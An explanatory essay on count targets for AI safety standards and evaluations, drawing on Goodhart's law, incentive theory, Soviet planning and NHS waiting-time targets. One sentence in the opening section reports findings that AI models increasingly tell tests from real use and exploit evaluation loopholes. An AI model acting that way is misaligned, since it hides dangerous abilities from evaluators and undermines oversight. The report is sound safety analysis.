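# Setting numerical targets for AI safety standards and evaluations

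## What is being counted, and why a count can mislead

Governments, standards bodies and companies that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often measure their progress by counting the standards they have published or the models they have tested. Some also set a *count target*, which is a goal to produce a certain number of items, such as China's target of 50 new AI standards by 2026. Such a target has a date, anyone can check whether it was met, and an official who misses it has to explain why. Whether it makes AI safer depends on what each item involves and on what the people who produced the items would otherwise have done with their time.

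### Standards and evaluations

In ordinary speech a standard is a level of quality, but people who write standards use the word for a published document that sets requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. The usual definition comes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which bring together national standards bodies. Electropedia's *standard* (2013) reproduces it: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition is still current, since the two organisations confirmed the guide, ISO/IEC (2004), again in February 2026. Firms follow a standard by choice unless a law makes it binding.

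Very different documents fit that description. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists areas where AI standards seem urgent, including terminology, testing methods, risk management, security and privacy, transparency, and training data. A glossary of AI terms and a procedure for testing whether a medical model fails on rare diseases would each add one to a national total.

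Committees of experts write these documents, and most of the experts have other jobs at companies, universities or public agencies. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, with a subcommittee for AI. Under ISO/IEC (1994), a draft adopted by the joint committee becomes an international standard only if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) describes the American approach as industry-led, market-driven and voluntary. In China, state bodies and industry associations both issue standards. Consensus takes time. To speed up the creation of AI standards and involve more people, NIST now writes preliminary texts called "zero drafts". It released one on public documentation of AI systems in July 2026.

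An *AI safety evaluation* is a test of an AI system's dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or safeguards. A tester may ask a model several hundred virology questions and compare its score with that of trained biologists. Another may have an AI agent work in a simulated company to see whether it breaks the rules, or spend a week trying to persuade a chatbot to comply with requests it normally refuses. Developers test their own models before release, and outside research groups and government bodies also run evaluations. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a network that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation founded in November 2024. Its members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

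Methods for evaluating AI are still young. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" measurement and evaluation for older, predictive systems while newer kinds were already spreading. In August 2026 NIST released a draft framework that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, so they don't have to rely on one-size-fits-all tests. This may well produce better tests, but it would also make a total number of evaluations harder to interpret, because any two of them would have less in common.

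### Forecast, report, target, reward

Suppose a standards agency expects its committees to publish 50 AI standards next year. It can use that number as a forecast, to plan meetings and hire translators, and at the end of the year it can report to the public how many standards were published. Neither use gives committee members much reason to behave differently. The agency can also put pressure on people to raise the number, either by making 50 a target that the committees are instructed to reach or by tying rewards to the count, such as a subsidy for each document or promotions for officials who reach 50.

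In practice, a figure collected for one use comes to be used for another. A minister who reads the annual report and asks why the figure has fallen is already starting to treat it as a target.

### From output to outcome

The path from a document or test to a fall in harm has four steps, and a count target sets only the first. *Output* means that the document or test exists. *Uptake* means that people use it, as when a firm adopts a standard, a regulator cites it, or a developer reads a test result before deciding on a release. *Compliance* means that they do what it requires. *Outcome* means that harm or risk falls. Lane describes a similar chain for assessing AI standards, from inputs and activities through outputs and outcomes to goals.

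A standard can go wrong at any point on the path. Lane notes that firms may ignore a standard because they have never heard of it, which better publicity could fix. They may also ignore it because it does not fit its purpose, a problem the committee needed to catch when it set its goals. Some standards do harm even when firms follow them, because governments can use technical requirements to keep out foreign products.

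The last step is the hardest to observe. To show that a standard reduced harm, a researcher needs a comparison group the standard did not affect and a way to account for everything else that changed in the meantime, which in AI is a great deal. Lane finds no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. She also cites an earlier NIST plan, which found that none of the projects in the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI dealt with monitoring how systems already in use affect society.

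Some evaluations have led developers to change what they release. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after pre-release tests failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Counting tests cannot show whether the risk of an attack fell. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Tests affected in this way still add to the count, even though people learn little from them.

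The cases below, from Soviet factories to AI safety tests, are judged by how far along the four steps their evidence reaches, which varies a good deal. Output figures can show that a target raised output, but not that anyone became safer.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A number that is informative when reported may lose its meaning once it becomes a target. The best-known statement of this problem comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people and firms in Britain wanted to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates to control the growth of money.

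Within a couple of years the relation had broken down. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the failure to banks' response to the new regime. They competed for deposits by paying such high interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Similar relations became unreliable in most developed countries at the time. Goodhart was intrigued that the worst breakdown almost always affected the measure of money that a central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

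In a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The paper was reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). Goodhart meant the line as a joke. *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry in Goodhart's own voice that a central-banking blog reposted in 2018, calls it a throwaway line that rested on "just some limited empirical observation". The entry also quotes a shorter version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

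Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is broader than the original, which concerned a relation that researchers had measured and that had held for years before anyone based policy on it. Nobody has established that places or industries with more AI standards are safer, so the number of standards may be a poor guide to safety even before a ministry makes it a target.

The encyclopedia entry adds that the people who set targets also want to claim success, so they may ignore it when they notice those below them manipulating the figure.

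In the mid-1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to test social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it grow, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law concerns the loss of information, and Campbell's law adds that the work itself can be damaged. In one of Campbell's examples, managers at an employment office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff held quick interviews that led nowhere. When managers judged them by the number of people they placed in jobs, a measure much closer to the intended outcome, the staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help.

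Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal, but it included a comparison from Chicago. People there distrusted the vote count, despite elaborate precautions against fraud, and widely trusted the census, which had few precautions. Campbell thought this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, while officials had until recently made little political use of the census.

Raising a measured number without the improvement that people take it to show has a common name, *gaming*. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model it formally. In their set-up a statistician scores people on several traits, and each person can inflate a trait at some cost. Let β be the weight of one trait in the score, a the amount of inflation, and c a number that says how steeply the cost of inflating rises. In the simplest case the person gains βa and pays ca²/2,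 and the best choice is

a = β / c.

If the statistician doubles the weight, inflation doubles. A statistician who knows c can predict the inflation and subtract it to recover an accurate score. But people keep inflating, because anyone who stopped would score lower than they deserved, and that effort is wasted. Similarly, a ministry that privately discounts a padded count may estimate the true figure fairly well, but people still waste effort on padding the count.

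Neither law implies that every target fails. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe recent attempts to distinguish mathematically between cases where pursuing a stand-in measure serves the real goal and cases where it harms it. For count targets, the most useful distinction comes from older work in economics.

### When counted and uncounted work compete

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in order to drill whatever the tests covered. The standard theory of incentives could not account for the opponents' worry because it assumed that each worker had a single, one-dimensional task. Holmstrom and Milgrom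 let the worker divide effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In this model, paying for results affects how workers divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

In the two-task version the worker puts some effort into a task that the employer can measure and some into a task that the employer cannot. The employer pays a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of measured output. Write B₁ for the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ for the value of a little more unmeasured work. If the measurement is exact, the best reward is

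α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

C₁₂ is how much more burdensome unmeasured work becomes for the worker with each extra unit of measured work, and C₂₂ is how much more burdensome it becomes with each extra unit of unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. The best reward for that extra unit is therefore its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

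Suppose an hour of drafting is worth 1, an hour of checking is worth 2, and each additional hour of drafting displaces half an hour of checking. The best reward for drafting is then 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. If drafting displaces more checking than that, the best reward is negative, and the employer should discourage drafting. If the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the whole expression is divided by a number greater than one, which pulls the reward closer to zero. If practice at one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is higher than it would be for the measured task alone.

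Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without these. Punctuality and the unmeasured qualities compete for the builder's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk.

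The proof depends on the assumption that workers take some pleasure in working, up to a limit, and so give some effort for a fixed wage. If that limit is close to zero, workers on a fixed wage do hardly any work, careful or otherwise, and the case for weak rewards is much less convincing.

Employers also have remedies other than weak rewards. They can find a way to check quality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often watch quality closely. Or they can give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, and pay only the first by results. As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, in which difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. That fits the theory, but it concerns business contracts. Applying the model to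 a standards committee is an argument by analogy, though a fairly natural one, because documents are easy to count but hard to judge for quality.

### An invented committee

Suppose a hypothetical committee has 12 expert-months available in a year. A thorough standard takes 4 expert-months and is worth 5 arbitrary units of safety. A thin standard takes 1 and is worth 0.5. The thin standard might be part of a longer text that the members divided so that it would count as several standards, a practice known as *splitting*. The ministry overseeing the committee can see how many standards it produces but not what they are worth.

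Without a quota, the committee does best to spend all 12 months writing three thorough standards, worth 15 in total. A quota of 3 changes nothing. To reach 6, the members have to give up one thorough standard and use the 4 months to write four thin ones, which raises the count by 3 but lowers the total value by 3. Each further swap has the same effect.

| Quota | Thorough standards | Thin standards | Highest possible total value |
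|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

From the first row to the last, the count quadruples and the value drops by 60%. This happens even though the committee members make the best use of their time that each quota allows, and none of them is lazy or dishonest.

Suppose instead that the members would have spent only 4 of their 12 months on the committee's work and produced one thorough standard, worth 5. A quota of 6 that makes them use all 12 months raises the value to 12. Even a quota of 12, the worst in the table, would raise it slightly, to 6. A count target can therefore help when people are doing too little work, but it can do harm when the problem is how they divide their effort.

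The gain depends on the members using all 12 months. The quickest way to publish 6 standards is to write 6 thin ones, which takes 6 months and yields a value of 3, less than the committee produced with no quota. A reviewer who can reject thin drafts could prevent this. Members may also publish fewer standards than they could in a good year because they fear the ministry will raise the next quota. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

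The ministry that set a quota of 6 receives 6 standards from the busy committee whose work fell in value from 15 to 12, from the idle one whose work rose from 5 to 12, and from the idle one whose work fell from 5 to 3. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out how the members spent the months before the quota, and then read the standards.

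## Soviet output plans and the choice of what to measure

Soviet planners had the same difficulty as the ministry in the invented example, but across a whole economy. They could see how much a factory produced but had trouble judging what the output was worth. The system took shape at the end of the 1920s. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set priorities, which planners turned into quotas for ministries and regions. Ministries and local authorities then divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices.

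A director whose factory missed its monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. Other managers shared the bonus, so they had a reason to help. Repeated failure could bring reprimands, a transfer and lasting damage to a career. Harrison takes the bonus figures from Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), an American study based on interviews and Soviet publications.

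### Tonnes, metres, pieces or roubles

Planners wanted physical amounts, such as tonnes of steel, so that they could match what some factories made with what others would use. But a steel mill rolls many thicknesses of sheet, and planners in Moscow could not set and check a separate figure for each. They had to add the products up in a common unit, which could be weight, length, number of pieces, or roubles at fixed prices. According to Harrison, most industrial quotas were in roubles, while quotas for food and timber were in weight or volume.

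Every unit for measuring output favours some goods over others. Economists still call this the problem of "success indicators", a name from Nove (1958), *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*. Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* gives examples. Mills made steel sheet too heavy because their plans were in tonnes, and an order for thin sheet put the plan at risk. Lorries made useless journeys to fulfil plans in tonne-kilometres (load multiplied by distance). In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about overly heavy chandeliers, whose makers also had plans in tonnes, and about oversized sofas, which were the easiest way for furniture factories to fulfil plans in roubles.

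Measuring output by value did not solve the problem, as the sofas show. Gross value includes the materials as well as the work done on them, so a factory could raise it by using more material or more expensive material. The same steel could also count several times, first at the mill and again in each product made from it. The CIA's *Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* gave double counting as one reason why official growth rates were too high. The official totals suggested that factories generally met their plans, but physical output figures for individual products showed that they could not have.

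Soviet leaders came to a similar view of gross output. In 1965 reform proposals, translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *On Improving Industrial Management*, they admitted that this measure did not encourage enterprises to make the goods people needed and in many cases held back improvements in quality and variety.

Nove called examples like the chandeliers "semi-anecdotal", and the evidence behind them has limits. Berliner spent seven months among former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons. Harrison points out that émigré witnesses had mostly held low-level posts and often knew of events only second-hand. Censors checked press reports before publication and released those that supported current policy. Such sources can show that a distortion occurred, but not what share of the country's steel or furniture it affected. The 1965 admission is stronger evidence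 because the leaders who made it were criticising their own system.

Berliner's informants also said that few managers dared to invent a figure outright, but that managers often met deadlines by "prolonging the day", or counting output from the start of the next month towards the month that had just ended. Managers also kept hidden stocks of equipment and materials in case supplies failed or the quota suddenly rose.

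Harrison found both habits in the archives. A textile factory near Vladimir met its 1952 plan using machines it was not supposed to have. In Cheliabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, builders finished more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, a year-end rush like the one in Chinese patent applications. In the last days of that year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

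### The nail factory

The most famous Soviet example is the story of a nail factory that makes huge quantities of tiny nails when its quota is set by number, and a few enormous ones when it is set by weight. Users of Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, traced the story to a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954, in which a crane holds up a gigantic nail. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager answers that this doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan all at once.

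In 1957 Newsweek reported a less extreme version as fact. It placed the factory at "Kubishev" on the Volga, presumably Kuibyshev, which is now Samara. The manager made only small nails when the quota was a number of nails, then only large ones when the authorities changed it to a weight. Medium nails helped with neither quota, so the factory had never made any. The passage gives no date or source. By the mid-1960s, Time's *Russia* was presenting the nail factory as a hypothetical case. It added a third version, with a quota in roubles, under the subheading "The Solid Gold Nail Factory".

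The giant nail was therefore satire. It is unknown whether a factory in Kuibyshev really switched from small nails to large ones. Newsweek may have repeated a joke as news, or the cartoonist may have exaggerated a real case. A factory in Tambov is a better example. Its plan was in tonnes, so it avoided switching to superior models of chemical equipment because they were lighter, according to a book on Soviet planning that one of the website's users cites.

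### The ratchet effect

Planners often based new targets on past results, so a good year could lead to a harder plan. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice over many periods. The manager weighs the higher reward for better performance now against the more ambitious targets that a feedback rule will set later as a result.

A simple version of such a model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a manager earns a bonus b for each tonne above the target and loses the same amount for each tonne below it. Each year planners move the target a fraction λ of the way towards the latest output, and the manager discounts future income at a yearly rate r. An extra tonne earns b this year. It also raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and in present value these increases cost the manager bλ/(r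 + λ). The extra tonne is therefore worth

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b × r/(r + λ).

If planners close half the gap each year and the manager discounts at 10%, the extra tonne is worth only a sixth of its bonus to the manager. The ratchet has less effect on managers who expect to change jobs soon, because they care less about later targets.

Soviet managers also had to reach a threshold to get their bonus, which could make holding back even more attractive. For example, a factory might be able to make 110 tonnes this year, thanks to unusually good supplies, but only 100 in each of the next two years. The plan is 100 tonnes. The manager gets a bonus of 30 for meeting the plan and 2 more for each tonne above it, and planners set each new plan at the highest output so far. A manager who produces 110 tonnes gets a bonus of 50 this year and nothing in the next two, because the plan is now out of reach.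 A manager who stops at 100 tonnes gets 30 every year, or 90 in total. If planners could credibly promise to leave the plan at 100, the manager would do best to produce 110 tonnes this year, which would raise the total bonus to 110 and give planners 10 more tonnes.

Harrison's archival work offers some support for the idea that managers avoided exceeding the plan by much because they feared a harder target. In the 16 cases of false reporting for which the records give the figure, no manager claimed less than 100% of the plan, and the median claim was only 100.9%, even though exceeding the plan paid well and the managers could have invented higher figures. But they may also have kept their claims modest to attract less attention.

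Later research suggests that the ratchet effect depends on circumstances. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial effect in an experiment, but it almost disappeared when there was competition in the labour market. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to test how past results affected managers' targets. Targets rose after good performance, but managers who had done well tended to find their next targets easier. This tendency was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible.

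Soviet planners could raise a quota without warning, so managers would have had little reason to trust a promise to leave it alone. As a partial remedy, the Soviet economist Evsei Liberman (1962) argued in *Improve Economic Management and Planning* for tying bonuses to profit under a stable norm for each branch of industry, so that managers would have less to gain by bargaining for easy plans.

### False reports and the officials who allowed them

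Some managers met their plans by reporting fictional goods, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied summaries of 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946 and 1947, along with 88 cases that party investigators judged proven between 1943 and 1962. In cases where the size of the fraud was recorded, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party's cases. Émigrés had described large frauds as rare. Both findings can be true, because serious cases were probably more likely to reach the files.

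A factory that greatly overstated its output usually needed accomplices, because buyers notice when goods fail to arrive. In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its monthly plan, although it needed until 15 September to finish. On the last day of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to make. The regional party secretary knew this and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the September plan, but it did not reach the target until 15 October. In the meantime it won third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the prize was undeserved, and their grumbling probably exposed the scheme.

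In 1960, officials and farm managers in the Ovruch district of Ukraine faced a potato shortage. The farms sold the state 2,000 tons on paper at 340 roubles a ton, for delivery in the spring. When spring came the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton. The farms had met their sales plan, and the state's buyers could show that they had bought and resold 2,000 tons. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, and workers in the industrial east of Ukraine never received the potatoes.

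When party investigators discovered such schemes, they usually did little. In four out of five proven cases, the heaviest penalty was a transfer to another post, and they considered prosecution in only one out of seven. Harrison found no relation between the punishment and the size of the fraud. The courts were much harsher during the crackdown of 1946 and 1947, but such campaigns were rare. Offenders in those years typically went to prison, and four people were sentenced to death.

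Regional officials often protected managers because they had to report fulfilled plans to their own superiors. Capable managers were scarce, and superiors could not easily tell whether someone had broken the rules for personal gain or to keep production going. False reports also sometimes did less damage than meeting the plan would have. After Khrushchev promised in 1958 to match American meat consumption within a few years, Riazan province pledged enormous deliveries. Officials slaughtered livestock, counted some meat more than once and reported future deliveries as complete. Harrison argues that meeting the plan more honestly would have meant killing even more animals, eventually leaving people with less to eat.

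### What the plans achieved

Despite the distortions and fraud, Soviet industry grew quickly, mainly by producing larger quantities of standardised goods, which inspectors could weigh or count. Metals, machinery and munitions also improved markedly in quality. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) lists nuclear weapons and the first satellite among the country's achievements, though both were complex goods with exceptional political priority.

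False reports probably do not explain much of this growth. Many schemes only moved output from one period to another. The tank factory, for example, did make its tanks, but two weeks late. Harrison thinks that petty cheating was fairly constant from year to year, and he concludes that fraud is unlikely to have distorted long-run growth rates, although it may have affected the figures for particular years.

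It is harder to establish how much the targets themselves contributed, because the state also invested heavily in industry and many countries industrialised without Soviet planning. Still, for goods such as steel and tanks, there is evidence of use as well as output, because other factories and the army were waiting for them.

### Comparing steel with standards

Standards are harder to measure than steel because a standard has no fixed size. A tonne is a poor measure of how useful a steel sheet is, but it is always the same amount of metal. Counting pages would reward long documents, and counting requirements would encourage committees to split one requirement into several.

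Bad steel is also easier to detect than a bad AI standard. A factory that receives sheet of the wrong thickness can see the problem at once, whereas a company may follow an AI standard for years before anyone learns whether it prevents harm. A company that finds the standard useless can ignore it without telling the committee. Soviet buyers were a weaker check than this suggests, though, because many helped to hide missing deliveries. The reformers of 1965 tried to give buyers more power by replacing gross output with output sold as the target, a change described in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Liberman Reforms*. The closest equivalent for standards would be to count the firms that adopt them, but someone would have to check that those firms follow them.

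The penalties for missing a target also differ. Few members of a standards committee would lose a third of their salary if the committee published 49 standards instead of 50, which probably makes outright fraud less likely. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6% of firms that paid senior executives no performance-related pay had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5% of firms where such pay made up more than half of the total. This is a correlation, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Fraud would also be difficult to hide, since anyone could ask for the text of a fictional standard.

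Milder forms of gaming carry less risk and are easier to imagine on a committee. Members might choose easy topics, publish an unfinished document in December, or save a completed draft for next year's quota, much as Soviet managers kept hidden stocks. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, pressure to produce the standards the ministry counts could draw effort away from checking them. The ministry may not object if it has to report the total to its own superiors, because it then has the same reason to accept weak standards as the leaders of Cheliabinsk had to accept apartment blocks without roofs.

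## Hospital waits in England and air quality in China

England's health service provides a better test of what targets achieve than the Soviet economy does. In 2000 the government began setting strict targets for hospital waits in England, while Scotland, which had much the same health service, had no such targets. Chinese cities had targets for clean air, and researchers could later use satellites and automatic monitors to check the figures city officials had reported.

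### Waiting-time targets in England

The National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and treats patients without charge, so it has long rationed planned operations by making people wait. A patient sees a family doctor, then waits for a specialist appointment, and then waits again for admission to hospital. In the early 1990s some people waited more than two years for admission. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) describes how the government responded in 2000 with a maximum wait that would shorten every year.

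| Financial year | Maximum wait in England (months) | Maximum wait in Scotland (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/01 | 18 | 12 |
| 2001/02 | 15 | 12 |
| 2002/03 | 12 | 12 |
| 2003/04 | 9 | 9 |
| 2004/05 | 6 (from December 2005) | 9 |

The English targets came with serious penalties. From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals or an ambulance service. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets and gave the most weight to a few of them. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs, and trusts that did well gained more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and describe it as a watered-down version of the Soviet system. Scotland also had maximum waits, but its government didn't publish figures for individual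 hospitals or punish managers who missed them.

Reported performance in England improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients in accident and emergency (A&E) departments stayed longer than the four-hour limit. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. In March 2003 English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

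Ambulance response times suggest that the penalties mattered a good deal. From 1996 ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999/2000 some still managed only 40%. The government made this a key target for star ratings in 2002/03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Other parts of the United Kingdom, which did not tie the ambulance target to star ratings, continued to miss it. But most of these figures came from the trusts whose ratings depended on them, so they cannot show on their own how much patients gained.

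### The comparison with Scotland

Propper and colleagues compared the two countries before and after 2000 using a method called difference in differences. It estimates the effect of a policy as

effect = (change in England) − (change in Scotland).

Anything that affects waiting times equally in both countries, such as a new surgical technique, cancels out in the comparison. The method gives a wrong estimate if waiting times in the two countries would have diverged anyway, but they had followed statistically similar trends before 2000.

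The share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data source. The lower figure is a drop of about 20% from the June 1997 level. The corresponding drops were about 35% for waits of more than nine months and 60% for waits of more than a year, so the targets had the most effect on the longest waits. Health spending had risen in both countries, possibly faster in England. When Propper and colleagues allowed for spending or staff numbers, the estimated effect was mostly smaller but did not disappear.

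They also found that Scotland's published waiting lists left out patients who had postponed treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority, among others. In December 2002 these patients made up 28% of everyone waiting. Scotland met its 12-month limit on the published figures but would have missed it under English rules for who counts as waiting. Even when a target carries no strong penalties, results can look better than they are if the people who report them also decide what to count.

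A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), examined how long treated patients had waited. It estimates that the targets reduced the average wait by 13 days. The wait at the 90th percentile, which nine out of ten patients did not exceed, fell by 55 days, while the wait at the 10th percentile grew by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than they would have without the targets, so they did not shorten waits simply by turning people away.

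Most of the 55-day difference comes from a rise in Scottish waits. In the regression, which allows for a trend common to both countries, the 90th-percentile wait after 2000 is 48 days higher in Scotland and 7 days lower in England. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would have risen as Scottish ones did if there had been no targets. This is plausible, because other research found similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland, but it means that the targets may have done more to keep waits from getting longer than to shorten them.

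Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that work nobody measures will suffer. Propper and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it. Emergency admissions did not fall, hospitals did not discharge patients sooner, and death rates did not indicate worse care. Hospitals did manipulate their waiting lists to some extent by suspending or removing patients, which stopped those patients' waits from counting. This did not harm patients' health on the available measures of quality.

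None of this separates the effect of the targets from the effects of the sanctions or of publishing each hospital's results, because England introduced all three together.

### How trusts gamed the targets

Bevan and Hood distinguish three types of gaming, all familiar from Soviet industry: ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortions. Under the threshold effect, a target of 75% puts pressure on a service at 60%, but gives a service at 90% no reason to stay there and may even allow it to slip. Output distortions occur when managers meet the target at the expense of work that it leaves out.

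A ministry that tries to prevent one of these problems can make another worse. If it bases each trust's target on that trust's past results, good trusts have something to aim for but also a reason to hide how well they can perform. If it sets one target for all trusts, the ratchet effect weakens, but performance clusters around the threshold.

The best evidence of gaming comes from ambulance services. If crews record arrival times honestly, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Charts from some trusts instead showed a tall spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also had some choice over when to start the clock and which calls to classify as life-threatening. That category made up less than 10% of emergency calls at some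 trusts and more than 50% at others. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in time, which would have left rural patients waiting longer.

A&E doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the waiting time was not counted until patients entered the hospital. Another target required emergency patients to have a hospital bed within 12 hours of admission, and some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

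Official figures for 2004/05 showed 96% of A&E patients spending less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey reported the same. The 19-point gap is large, although patients may have misremembered and the official figure may also have been wrong. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients had noticed an improvement, though a smaller one than the official statistics suggested.

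The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe occurred in the eye department of a large hospital. The department met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is the trade-off between measured and unmeasured work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. National averages for death rates or emergency admissions could not have revealed this harm.

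Bevan and Hood estimate that between 7% and 33% of trusts in the studies they reviewed engaged in gaming. The lower figure matches the results of spot checks in 2002, when auditors found evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 trusts. They found errors of some kind at 19 of the 41. These figures are rough because no one systematically audited the data behind the ratings. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suspect that it suited ministers, who wanted good results to announce. Like the regional party secretaries who protected Soviet factory directors, ministers had little reason to look closely at the data.

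Bevan and Hood sort people into four types by how they respond to the chance to cheat. "Saints" report their own failures, as a London hospital did when it suspended its heart and lung transplants in 2000. "Honest triers" don't volunteer bad news but don't falsify figures either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but bend the rules when they have a reason and an opportunity. For example, many family doctors' practices met a target to see patients within 48 hours by refusing to book appointments any further ahead. "Rational maniacs" reject the government's aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood worry mostly about honest people becoming reactive gamers once they see that they lose stars by being honest.

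*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman's study of the four-hour target, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. It found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of any of the side effects that critics had predicted. These findings don't contradict the accounts of patients held in ambulances. Inspections and surveys of doctors can establish that a practice occurred, while a study of every trust can better show whether it was common or harmful enough to affect national results. Together, these sources suggest that gaming of the A&E target was real but did not cancel out the gains.

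### The four-hour target and deaths

The government hoped that shorter A&E waits would also improve patients' health. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tested whether the four-hour target achieved this. Every English hospital had the same target, so they could not compare hospitals with and without it. They relied instead on bunching, the tendency of results to pile up next to a limit. In A&E records, an unusually large number of patients leave shortly before four hours. The target should have little influence on waits far from the limit, so researchers can extend the pattern of those waits to estimate how all waits would have been distributed without the target, and then compare that estimate with the actual records.

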